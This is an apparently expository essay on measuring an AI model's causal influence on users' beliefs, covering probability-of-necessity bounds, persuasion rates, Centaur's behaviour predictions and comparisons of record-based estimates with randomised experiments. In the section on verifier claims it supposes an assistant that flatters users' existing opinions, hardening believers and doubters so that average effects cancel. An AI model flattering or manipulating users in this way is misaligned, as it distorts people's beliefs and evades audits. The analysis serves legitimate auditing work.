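A controlled trial can show a message's average effect on a population, but not its effect on the supplement user, because nobody's belief can be observed both with the message, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Even with millions of participants, a trial gives one distribution of beliefs with the message and another without it, but not how the two pair up within individuals. The verifier's question is at the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy, while a trial provides evidence at the interventional level.

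### How the two distributions could pair up

Suppose a random half of a trial's participants read the assistant's answer about the supplement and the other half read no answer. Afterwards, 60% of the readers and 40% of the non-readers believe that the supplement works, so the average effect is 20 percentage points. Each participant is one of four types, and the table shows two mixtures of types that would both produce these results.

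| Type of participant | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Believes only with the answer | 20% | 60% |
| Believes either way | 40% | 0% |
| Believes neither way | 40% | 0% |
| Believes only without the answer | 0% | 40% |

In mixture A, the answer turned one person in five into a believer and had no effect on anyone else. In mixture B, it changed everyone's mind, turning some people into believers and others into nonbelievers. Mixture B is far-fetched for an ordinary answer about a supplement, but the trial data provide no evidence against it or any mixture in between.

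Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the exact limits. Let p₁ be the share who believe with the message and p₀ the share who believe without it. The share whom the message turned into believers, which they call the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

If 60% of participants would believe a claim with the message and 40% would believe it without the message, the share whom the message converts could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It can't exceed 60% because anyone converted must be among both the 60% who would believe with the message and the 60% who would not believe without it.

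A verifier looking at one conversation also knows that the user read the answer and believes the claim. The relevant quantity is then the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that she would not have believed otherwise, given that she read the answer and believes. In a randomised trial,

PN = PNS / p₁,

so it lies between 0.2/0.6, or one third, and 0.6/0.6, or 1.

Civil courts apply a similar test, called "but for". As Pearl describes it, a defendant is responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action. Since PN is at least 1 − p₀/p₁, it must exceed one half whenever the message more than doubles the rate of belief. Courts have often required such a doubling, which Tian and Pearl call a conservative reading of "more probable than not". In the supplement trial the rate rises by a factor of only 1.5, so a court using this rule would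 not hold the assistant responsible, even though PN could be as high as 1.

### Assuming that the message puts nobody off

Analysts often get a single answer by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the message doesn't stop anyone from believing. Under that assumption, only mixture A is possible, so the message converted exactly 20% of participants and PN is exactly one third.

These are the lowest figures that the data allow. If the concern is that an assistant talks people into a false claim, a developer who assumes monotonicity therefore reports the smallest number of victims consistent with the trial. The assumption needs its own defence, since messages sometimes backfire. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan describe an experiment that gave people subscriptions to either a left-wing or a right-wing newspaper. The Democratic share of the vote rose in both groups, though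 the rise in the right-wing paper's group was not statistically significant. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) considers monotonicity and an alternative assumption based on conditional independence, and acknowledges that both may fail in practice.

The verifier can partly test monotonicity with records of people who chose for themselves whether to read the answer. Tian and Pearl show that if monotonicity holds, the overall rate of belief in those records must lie between p₀ and p₁. A rate outside that range means that monotonicity fails or that the trial and the records describe different populations, but a rate inside it does not rule out either problem.

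### Combining the trial with chat logs

Such records can also narrow PN without any assumption about backfiring. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, whose numbers they admit they contrived, 16 per 1,000 patients die with the drug in a trial and 14 per 1,000 die without it. The trial alone, with monotonicity, puts PN at 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who avoid it. The deaths among avoiders amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is the number who would die if nobody took the drug. Every taker who died would therefore have survived without it, so PN is 1.

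The same reasoning gives a less dramatic result for the supplement. In the earlier survey, half of the users read the answer, and 68% of readers and 32% of non-readers believed. We assume the trial sampled the same population.

- Non-readers who believe make up 16% of all users. The trial shows that 40% would believe if nobody read the answer, so the other 24% must be readers who would have believed anyway.
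- Readers who do believe make up 34% of all users. At least 34 − 24 = 10% therefore owe their belief to the answer.
- Readers who would not have believed otherwise make up 50 − 24 = 26%, so at most 26% owe their belief to it.

For a user who chose to read the answer and believes it, PN lies between 10/34 (29%) and 26/34 (76%). This range is narrower than one third to 1, but it still includes one half. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can tighten such limits further.

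### What measuring people beforehand buys

Suppose the researchers had asked participants before the trial how they felt about supplements in general, and the responses split the sample equally into enthusiasts and sceptics. Among enthusiasts, 90% believe with the answer and 70% without it. Among sceptics, the rates are 30% and 10%. The averages are still 60% and 40%, but the limits are much closer together.

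| | With answer | Without | Share converted | PN for a reader who believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 90% | 70% | 20% to 30% | 22% to 33% |
| Sceptics | 30% | 10% | 20% to 30% | 67% to 100% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 20% to 30% | 33% to 50% |

The answer can convert at most 30% of enthusiasts, because the other 70% would have believed anyway, and at most 30% of sceptics, because only 30% of them believe after reading it. For the whole sample, the upper limit on the share converted therefore falls from 60% to 30%, and the upper limit on the share put off falls from 40% to 10%. Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that calculating the limits separately for each kind of person and then averaging them gives the tightest range possible without further assumptions.

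The average effect is 20 points in both halves, but a sceptic who believes after reading the answer probably believes because of it, while an enthusiast probably would have believed anyway. For a claim about one user, her likely belief without the message therefore matters at least as much as the size of the effect. A rating from before the conversation is an obvious trait to measure. It is a poor substitute for Y(0), but here it only has to sort people into groups, because the control participants in each group show how common the belief is without the message.

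More measurement narrows the range further, but rarely to a single value. Kallus shows that the data determine the share exactly only if, for practically every kind of person, everyone of that kind gives the same response under at least one of the two conditions. Suppose a learned predictor of belief, fitted to trial data, correctly predicts that people like the user believe 95% of the time with the answer and 5% of the time without it. PN is then at least about 95%. If it correctly predicts 50% under both conditions, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Both predictions are right about the group, but we can infer almost nothing about the person from the 50% prediction.

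Fitting a network to both logs and trials still doesn't determine what would have happened to one person. Xia and colleagues give an example with three slot machines, each of which pays out 40% of the time, both when customers choose it and when someone makes them play it. In one model of the casino, the payouts don't depend on which machine the customer would choose. In another, the casino predicts each customer's choice and sets the payouts accordingly, so that a customer who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. Both models predict the same results for every experiment on the machines, but they give that customer different chances of winning on machine 0.

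### The persuasion rate

Economists who study the media often report another quantity, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007. Between 1996 and 2000, some American towns got the conservative channel Fox News on cable and others did not. Its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That sounds negligible, but most people in those towns didn't watch the channel, and some viewers would have voted Republican anyway. The persuasion rate is the share of people moved among those whom the message reached and who were not already convinced:

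f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀).

Here y_T and y_C are the shares who take the desired action in the treatment and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares exposed to the message, and y₀ is the share who would act without it. In a New Haven experiment that they reanalysed, turnout was 46.3% among people whom canvassers tried to visit and 42.2% among the rest, and the canvassers reached 27% of their targets. The persuasion rate is therefore 4.1 / (0.27 × 57.8), or 26%. For Fox News, they estimated a rate of 3 to 8% if the audience is anyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11 to 28% if it is only those who watched for at least a full half-hour.

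In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) object that f does not in general describe any actual population. Its numerator covers people whose exposure depended on their group, while y₀ covers everyone, and the usual approximation to f can exceed 100%. Jun and Lee define the rate directly as the probability that a person believes with the message, given that she would not believe without it. Under monotonicity this equals (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), which is one third in the supplement trial. Without monotonicity, it could be anywhere from one third to 1.

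A later paper, Jun and Lee's *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024), calls this the forward rate and pairs it with a backward rate, which is the probability of necessity. If one message raises belief from 90% to 95% and another raises it from 5% to 10%, both have an average effect of 5 points. Under monotonicity, the first message converted half of the people who would not otherwise have believed, but only about 5% of its believers owe their belief to it. For the second message, these figures are reversed. An auditor who reports only the average effect omits both rates, which a user would want to know.

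### Three claims a verifier might make

A randomised trial of reasonable size can support the claim that the messages it tested have a small average effect in the population it studied. The effects on individuals may still be large, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out. For example, an assistant that flatters people's existing opinions could make believers more certain and doubters more doubtful, with an average effect near zero.

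To claim that the effect is small in every measured subgroup, a verifier needs a much larger trial that recorded people's traits beforehand. With 1,000 people in each condition and belief near 50%, the margin of error on the average effect is about 4 points. Dividing them into twenty equal subgroups raises the margin within each to about 20 points. A predictor can reduce this by borrowing information from similar subgroups, provided that they really are similar. Splitting people by prior opinion would expose the flattering assistant, but equal effects across subgroups do not imply equal effects on individuals. Holland suggests comparing subgroups as a partial check on whether a treatment affects everyone alike. The enthusiasts and sceptics would pass this check because the average effect is 20 points in each group, even though an individual's yes-or-no belief either changes or doesn't, and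 so cannot change by 20 points.

No trial can prove that the message did not move this particular person. A verifier can at best show that it probably didn't, when people like her nearly always believe without the message. If 95% of them believe without it and 97% with it, PN is at most 5/97, or about 5%. If a user's group is evenly divided, even a subgroup effect of exactly zero supports no conclusion about whether the message moved that user.

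Whether a safety specification needs this last claim is disputed. A specification governs how a system will treat people it has not yet encountered, so its writers are in much the same position as the education director in Holland's example, who is choosing a reading programme for a whole state and therefore cares about the average. European regulators also lean towards the average. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* tell authorities to consider the "average" individual in the targeted group. They require a plausible causal link and likely effects, not proof that a given person's behaviour changed. They also note that the similar test in consumer law is not statistical, so authorities need not show that some percentage of people were affected.

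The opposing view is that manipulation wrongs the person manipulated, even if another user was put off the same falsehood. The EU AI Act's wording supports this view, since it refers to causing people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines present the ban as protecting human dignity and keeping individuals from becoming "mere tools" for someone else's ends. The guidelines also let authorities examine specific individuals where the manipulation is highly personalised, and an assistant that writes every answer for one user comes close to that by design.

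For a specification, the subgroup claim seems the right standard, together with a ceiling on the largest share of people the message could have converted. The ceiling partly addresses the concern for individuals, because it counts people moved in one direction without subtracting those moved in the other, and a trial can verify it. No developer could ever show that it had met a requirement to move no individual. An average alone is too lax, since the flattering assistant would pass. A complaint from one user is different because it concerns her own counterfactual. A verifier can report only a range for PN in that case, and a court would have to decide what to do when the range falls on both sides of one half, as one third to 1 does.

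## Models fitted to recorded choices in psychology experiments

Psychology experiments provide better data than chat logs for training a model to predict belief, because the experimenter controls what each participant sees, often by random assignment. A model trained on many such experiments could in principle learn both what people usually choose and what changes their choices. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

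### Centaur and its scores

Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset they assembled of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote each participant's whole session as plain text, beginning with the instructions and then describing what the person saw, what they chose and what resulted on each trial. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out at unknown rates. Others deal with gambles, memory or learning categories. The researchers left Llama's own weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of its size, using only errors in predicting human responses.

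The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower is better, and an even guess between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. Centaur's average score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

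Binz and colleagues then tried it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option added to a two-option bandit task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

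In six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur again scored better than Llama, though in one the difference could have been due to chance.

The specialised models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody in an experiment, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to each person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit specialised models to each participant separately.

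### Why the next choice is easier to predict than an effect

Suppose an experimenter pays half the participants by results and the other half a flat fee, and payment by results makes people cautious. To predict trial 20 for someone paid by results, a model is given 19 earlier choices that are already cautious. It can predict more caution for this group than for the other without having learned anything about payment.

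An analyst who wants to know what a participant would have chosen for a flat fee can edit the sentence about payment. But the transcript will still contain 19 cautious choices that the participant might not have made for a flat fee. The payment scheme partly caused those choices, so holding them fixed hides some of its effect, just as adjusting for a price lookup hid part of the effect of the supplement answer. To estimate the whole effect, the analyst has to have the model generate the sequence again from the first trial.

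Binz and colleagues tested how much the earlier trials contributed to Centaur's predictions in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later payments. With the full transcript, Centaur did better than the estimated noise ceiling, the best score that the randomness in people's answers should allow. It could do so because the usual estimate ignores context. When Centaur had to predict each response without the rest of the transcript, it only matched the specialised models, at about half the ceiling, so its lead in these two experiments came from that context.

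Namazova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that ignores rewards. In a reversal learning task, one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through, these probabilities swap without warning. Their repetition model predicts that a person will repeat her last choice with some fixed probability. An idealised participant might pick option 1 for 55 trials, notice the swap, and pick option 2 for the remaining 45. From trial 2 onwards, guessing that she will repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99, missing only trial 56.

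When the repetition model makes the choices itself, it starts on either option at random and switches about once in 99 trials, regardless of the rewards. Over many runs, it chooses option 1 half the time both before and after the swap. It would do the same if the options never swapped, so its estimate of the swap's effect is zero, despite its predictive accuracy of 99%. In fact, the swap changed 45 of the participant's 100 choices, assuming she would otherwise have stayed with option 1.

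### Letting Centaur make the choices

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices on three tasks, adding each choice and the resulting reward to the transcript. On reversal learning, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but its own choices shifted only weakly after the rewards swapped. In some of the 32 runs it stayed with one option throughout, and in others it stayed near an even split. Llama came closer to the right pattern. A model can therefore predict choices better than another model and still be worse at generating them on the same task. The test does not measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour, because the choices to be predicted came from a simple learning rule, not from people.

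The horizon task bears more directly on whether a model can predict effects, and the comparison here used human data. Participants make four instructed choices and then get either one free choice or six. People with six are more willing to try the option that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. This difference is an effect of the number of free choices, which the experimenter controls. Centaur had been trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. But the choices it generated did not show the difference between conditions, so someone using it to estimate the effect of a longer horizon would have concluded that there was none.

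Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur by running it on its own choices, which they call a much stronger test than prediction. They report that it passed on the same horizon task, earning an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and exploring uncertain options to a similar degree. The points result is compatible with Namazova and colleagues' findings, since a simulated participant can match people's average reward without reacting to the horizon. The exploration result is harder to reconcile with those findings. The two groups used different measures, and the disagreement looks unresolved.

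A third result in Centaur's favour comes from a study where participants predicted moves in economic games. They found human players easier to predict than an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur was also more accurate for human players (64%) than for the artificial one (35%). Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. Because this result is a difference between two conditions, it is better evidence of counterfactual validity than any of the likelihood scores, but it is a single effect.

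In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants have to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The test was not in Centaur's training data, and a specialised model beat Centaur on it at both prediction and generation. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

### Removing the instructions or the history

Researchers can also change the conditions by rewriting the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the transcripts by deleting the instructions, replacing them with an order to answer J every time, or deleting everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. It always did worse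 than with the original instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

This conclusion goes further than the test allows. The participants never received the order to answer J, and the transcripts showed them giving other answers. A good predictor given an order followed by twenty trials of disobedience should predict more disobedience. To find out whether Centaur can predict the effect of such an order, researchers would have to give people the order and compare their choices with Centaur's from the first trial. But the test does show that Centaur can get a high score without a description of the task, so the score is poor evidence that it has learned how behaviour depends on the description. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding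 makes the related point that if the training and test samples contain the same shortcuts, the test will not expose them. Centaur's held-out participants did the same experiments as the people in its training data.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the choice history from the task information. Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when the transcript did not describe the task, and it underperformed on other tasks when they removed the history. They argue that it may have learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

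A broader study qualifies this. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, made similar deletions in 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

R = (ln *k* − score after the deletion) / (ln *k* − original score),

where *k* is the number of options. If a model scores 0.44 on a two-option task and 0.48 without the instructions, R is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84. This happens to be the average they found for deleting instructions, which fits Liu and Ding's result. Replacing what participants saw and won with placeholders such as "some points" lowered R to −0.12, and leaving only the choices lowered it to −0.26. Choice history therefore isn't enough in most experiments, and the shortcut that Xie and Zhu found seems to be specific to certain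 tasks.

A model with no information could still get an R of zero by guessing evenly, so the negative values mean that the strange format must have misled these models. The drop therefore probably overstates how much they rely on the content. Oh and Gobet also did not run these deletions on Centaur itself. Their result does make it likely that models of this kind use what participants saw, but it does not show whether they would respond correctly if that information changed.

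Other critics have tested Centaur under conditions far from those in its training data. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that simple manipulations and absurd instructions make Centaur behave in ways no person would. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, mentions that it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. A model whose recall does not decline as lists get longer is wrong about the effect of list length, even if it predicts people's recall of short lists well.

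Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments, which weakens any test that edits the transcripts. Where participants reacted to images or timed signals, there is no human response to a reworded sentence. This weakness would matter less for an AI assistant's answers, because the user and the model read the same text.

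### Model size and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet also trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Size made little difference to the models' scores on new participants in the same experiments. The eight most comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, a range that includes the 0.524 they got when they reproduced Centaur. Training on human choices improved the scores by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within one model family improved them by only 0.019.

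On eighteen experiments outside Psych-101, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had no training on human choices, although all fourteen had beaten it on Psych-101. Two models can therefore predict held-out participants equally well even though one is much more accurate under new conditions. An auditor choosing between them would need to test them on experiments that neither was trained on.

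More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since each doubling of the number of participants brought a smaller gain. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they did not test this. They also point out that no participant in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment, so a model cannot learn from these data how the same person behaves in different tasks.

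### Starting from a Bayesian model

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) combine a Bayesian observer model with a neural network in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*. They first distill the Bayesian model into the network by training the network on artificial examples generated from the model until it gives nearly the same answers. They then train the network further on human responses and keep the version that best predicts responses set aside from training.

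One of the four cases is the "number game". A hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and a participant who has seen a few of them judges which others it would produce. If she sees 66 and 78, the program might be producing even numbers (there are 50) or multiples of 6 (there are 16). If it draws at random, this pair is about ten times as likely under "multiples of 6", because (50/16)² ≈ 9.8. The Bayesian model therefore gives 53% to multiples of 6 and 5% to even numbers. Most people either don't think of multiples of 6 or find the idea less compelling. After the network is trained on human answers, its predictions put 46% of the weight on even numbers.

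For 51 sets of numbers that it had not trained on, the hybrid's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who said yes. The correlation was 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on human answers. The hybrid also predicted best in the other three cases, which involved logical rules, classifying shapes and following instructions in an invented language. In the language task, the human training data came from just 166 people. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the same method to the pricing of financial options, where the combined model also outperformed both of its components.

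These tests are more informative about counterfactual validity than Centaur's main scores. The experimenter chose the evidence, and the number game test used new evidence. The network had to predict from the evidence because its input did not include the participant's earlier responses, except for a few answers within the same set in the logical task. Lake and colleagues also trained the network on one experiment about classifying shapes and tested it on another from six years later, which had different instructions and participants. It achieved about 88% of the improvement gained by training on the later study's own participants, though the underlying task was the same in both studies.

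After the second stage, the network need not obey Bayes' rule, so a modeller can no longer use a stated prior and likelihood to work out how it will respond to different evidence, as they could with the Bayesian model. The method also needs a Bayesian model to start from, which is fairly easy to write for numbers and shapes but much harder for an assistant's answer in ordinary words.

### New people and new questions

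A built-in theory should help most when conditions change, and *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) supports this. It uses data from 44 groups of participants who stated the sure sum they considered as good as a given gamble, and compares two economic models, expected utility and prospect theory, with two flexible black-box methods, random forests and kernel regression. When the training and test data came from the same group, both black boxes predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the differences were small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's.

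The order reversed when models trained on one group were tested on another. Each error was divided by the smallest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to the new group. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest's bad cases were much worse.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a model that has learned only that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. The model must then value a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of one in ten and $10 otherwise, for which people would accept $11. Expected utility, fitted to the first gamble, predicts a little under $11, while a decision tree fitted to the same gamble predicts $3 again. When Andrews and colleagues restricted the data to 30 groups that had valued almost exactly the same gambles, the black boxes transferred as well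 as the economic models. So the black boxes could predict the answers of new people but had trouble with new questions. A verifier who wants to know how a user would have responded to a different answer usually needs a prediction about new text, which is the harder kind of transfer.

Models with a theory may not always be safer, for two reasons. First, the black boxes in this study had learned only from one group's data, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. The gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups. Second, a theory helps with new conditions only if it is right about them. In Centaur's test with a third option, where lower scores are better, the specialised model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among three options, while Centaur scored 0.42.

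Andrews and colleagues note that their method can also measure errors in predicted effects, meaning the gap between the effect a model predicts for a new place and the effect measured there in an experiment. For changes in policy, the method needs a set of past changes with data from before and after each one. A company that kept such records for changes to its assistant could estimate how far off the next prediction is likely to be, if the next change resembled the earlier ones.

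### Experiments in which nobody tries to persuade

These experiments vary the payouts, the number of choices left or the rule to be learned, but almost none involve an attempt to change the participant's mind. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 is largely about learning and decision-making, and that they hope to add social psychology later. One Psych-101 experiment comes fairly close to advice, since participants choose between two products using ratings from four experts. But the experts have known accuracies, from 60% to 90%, and participants have no reason to suspect that any of them is trying to sell a product.

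By contrast, how much an assistant's reports change the supplement user's beliefs depends on whether she thinks the assistant is impartial. The training data for a model fitted to bandit tasks include many examples of people learning from rewards, but hardly any of people judging a speaker's motives, resisting pressure or noticing flattery.

Accuracy can vary widely even between similar questions. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures a language model's predictions by how many real observations a conventional model would need to match them. Within one American household survey, that number was about 20 for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. Persuasion is further from bandit tasks than wages are from home ownership, so Centaur's success on tasks involving magic carpets and an extra option is weak evidence that it could predict the effect of a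 persuasive message.

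## Estimates of influence from platform records, checked against randomised experiments

A model that fits its records perfectly can still misestimate effects. Researchers can measure these errors in practice with a within-study comparison. They estimate the effect of some influence from records alone, then compare the estimate with the result of a randomised experiment on the same influence. If both use the same population and measurements, any gap beyond sampling error is a mistake in the estimate from records.

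### Job training and the missing control group

The best-known early example is a 1986 paper by the economist Robert LaLonde, which *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reanalyses. An American programme had given up to a year of supervised work to people with very poor job prospects. The programme assigned places at random, and it raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde replaced the real control group with men from national surveys, as an analyst without an experiment would have to.

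The men in one of these surveys had earned about $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Comparing the two groups without adjustment put the programme's effect at −$15,578. Adjusting for all the recorded traits, including earlier earnings, gave −$1,228, which still had the wrong sign. Tests of how well each statistical model fitted the data were little help in identifying which estimates were close to the experimental result.

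In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came much closer to the experimental result, using a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also known. They compared trainees with survey members who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with particular recorded traits receives the treatment. Their estimates were close to the experimental figure of $1,794 for this subset.

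Imbens and Xu suspect that this success gave researchers false confidence. They used a range of modern methods to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect must be zero, but every estimate from the survey data was large and negative. Statisticians use the term placebo outcome, or negative control outcome, for one that the treatment cannot have affected. These estimates suggest that the trainees differed from the survey members in ways the records did not capture, so the match on 1978 earnings may have been partly luck.

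An estimate can also be correct on average but very wrong for particular kinds of people. In the experimental data, estimated effects for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With one of the surveys as the comparison group, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the two averages nearly agreed. The range narrowed when Imbens and Xu dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, but effects on subgroups remained harder to recover than averages. A safety specification that limits effects in every subgroup depends on these harder estimates.

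They advise beginning with how people came to receive the treatment, then checking for overlap and running placebo tests. Some records pass these checks. In a study of lottery players, the researchers knew each person's earnings for six years before the win, and the placebo tests supported the estimates. Repeated earlier measurements of the outcome seem especially valuable, because they reflect many of the unrecorded differences between people.

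### Links shared by friends on Facebook

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) makes the same comparison for an influence that spreads through messages. When a Facebook user shares a link, friends may see it and share it too. For a small random fraction of user-link pairs, Facebook had hidden friends' posts of the link from the user. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw such a post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

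Eckles and Bakshy then replaced this control group with 677 million other cases in which a user had not been exposed to a friend's post of the link. For each website, they estimated the probability that a user would be exposed, sorted the cases into narrow bands by that probability, and compared exposed with unexposed users within each band.

An invented example shows how this changes the answer. Suppose regular readers of a newspaper share its links 0.05% of the time unprompted, and everyone else does so 0.01% of the time. If regular readers make up 10% of the unexposed cases, the raw sharing rate among the unexposed is 0.014%. But if they make up 80% of the exposed cases, the rate at which exposed users would have shared anyway is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.01% = 0.042%, three times as high.

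The quality of the real estimates depended on which traits went into the calculation.

| Traits used | Estimated increase in sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | about 22 times | 231% |
| Basic traits and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 29% |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 times | under 10% |
| Experiment | 6.8 times | |

Adjusting for demographics barely reduced the original bias. An adjustment that included one closely related past behaviour, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, removed 91% of it. The full model removed over 97%, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

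The success did not extend to the fifth of websites that had been least popular beforehand. Hardly anyone had a record of sharing links to them, and all the estimates from records remained similarly biased. Eckles and Bakshy warn that studies of new behaviours may have the same problem. An assistant's answer about a supplement that the user has never heard of would be such a case.

### Advertisements on Facebook

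In a later comparison on the same platform, estimates from platform records matched experimental results poorly. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments from 2019 and 2020, with a median of about 7 million users. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. The outcomes included viewing a page, adding an item to a basket and buying something. The paper reports effects as "lift", the increase in an outcome as a percentage of its rate without the advertisement.

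The researchers imitated an advertiser who had run no experiment by discarding the control group and comparing users in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who did not. They had over 5,000 features for each user, including interests, past activity and Facebook's estimate of how likely the person was to do what the advertiser wanted.

Their better method was double machine learning. One neural network predicts the outcome from a user's features and whether she saw the advertisement, which gives a predicted Y(0) for each person who did see it. A second network predicts who will see it. The method uses the second network to correct the first one's errors, giving most weight to unexposed users who look like exposed ones. Each network predicts only for users it was not trained on, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result.

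| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median estimate from records |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% |

Propensity score matching did worse, with medians of 173%, 176% and 64%. Double machine learning usually improved on a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users, but it removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome.

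Gordon and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the outcome network's accuracy on held-out users and the accuracy of the estimated effect, although the network's accuracy varied widely between campaigns. This is direct evidence, from hundreds of experiments, that an auditor cannot use predictive accuracy to identify trustworthy estimates.

### What drove exposure, and who recorded it

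The two studies used the same platform and similar statistical methods, so the difference probably comes from how people were exposed. A user sees a friend's link because of who her friends are and what they like. Friends tend to have similar tastes, and a user's past sharing is a good record of her own. The data therefore captured the main confounder, the user's tastes, at least for popular websites.

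A user sees an advertisement because it won an auction, which depends on the advertisers' bids and the platform's constantly updated prediction of whether this user will do what the advertiser wants. In effect, the system selects people partly by their expected outcome. Users must also visit that day and scroll far enough to see the advertisement, and people who are more active online are more likely to buy things online anyway. Facebook did not keep the details of each auction. The researchers had its prediction from when a user was first considered in an auction, but not the later ones. They call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", and doubt that platforms could justify the cost of storing what the method needs.

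How far off an estimate is also depends on the size of the true effect. In both studies, the whole error comes from the estimated rate without exposure, because the rate with exposure is observed. The full model for shared links put the rate without exposure about 9% too low. For an advertising campaign with the median true and estimated lifts, the equivalent error is between 15% and 30%, which is worse, but by less than the headline results suggest. An error of 15% would have turned the 6.8-fold effect of a friend's link into an 8-fold one, which is tolerable, but for purchases it turned a lift of 5% into one of 24%.

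The same difficulty is likely to affect estimates of an assistant's influence whenever that influence is modest. Suppose 42% of users believe a claim after reading an answer, and 40% would have believed it anyway. An analyst who underestimates the second figure by a tenth, putting it at 36%, will report an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 2.

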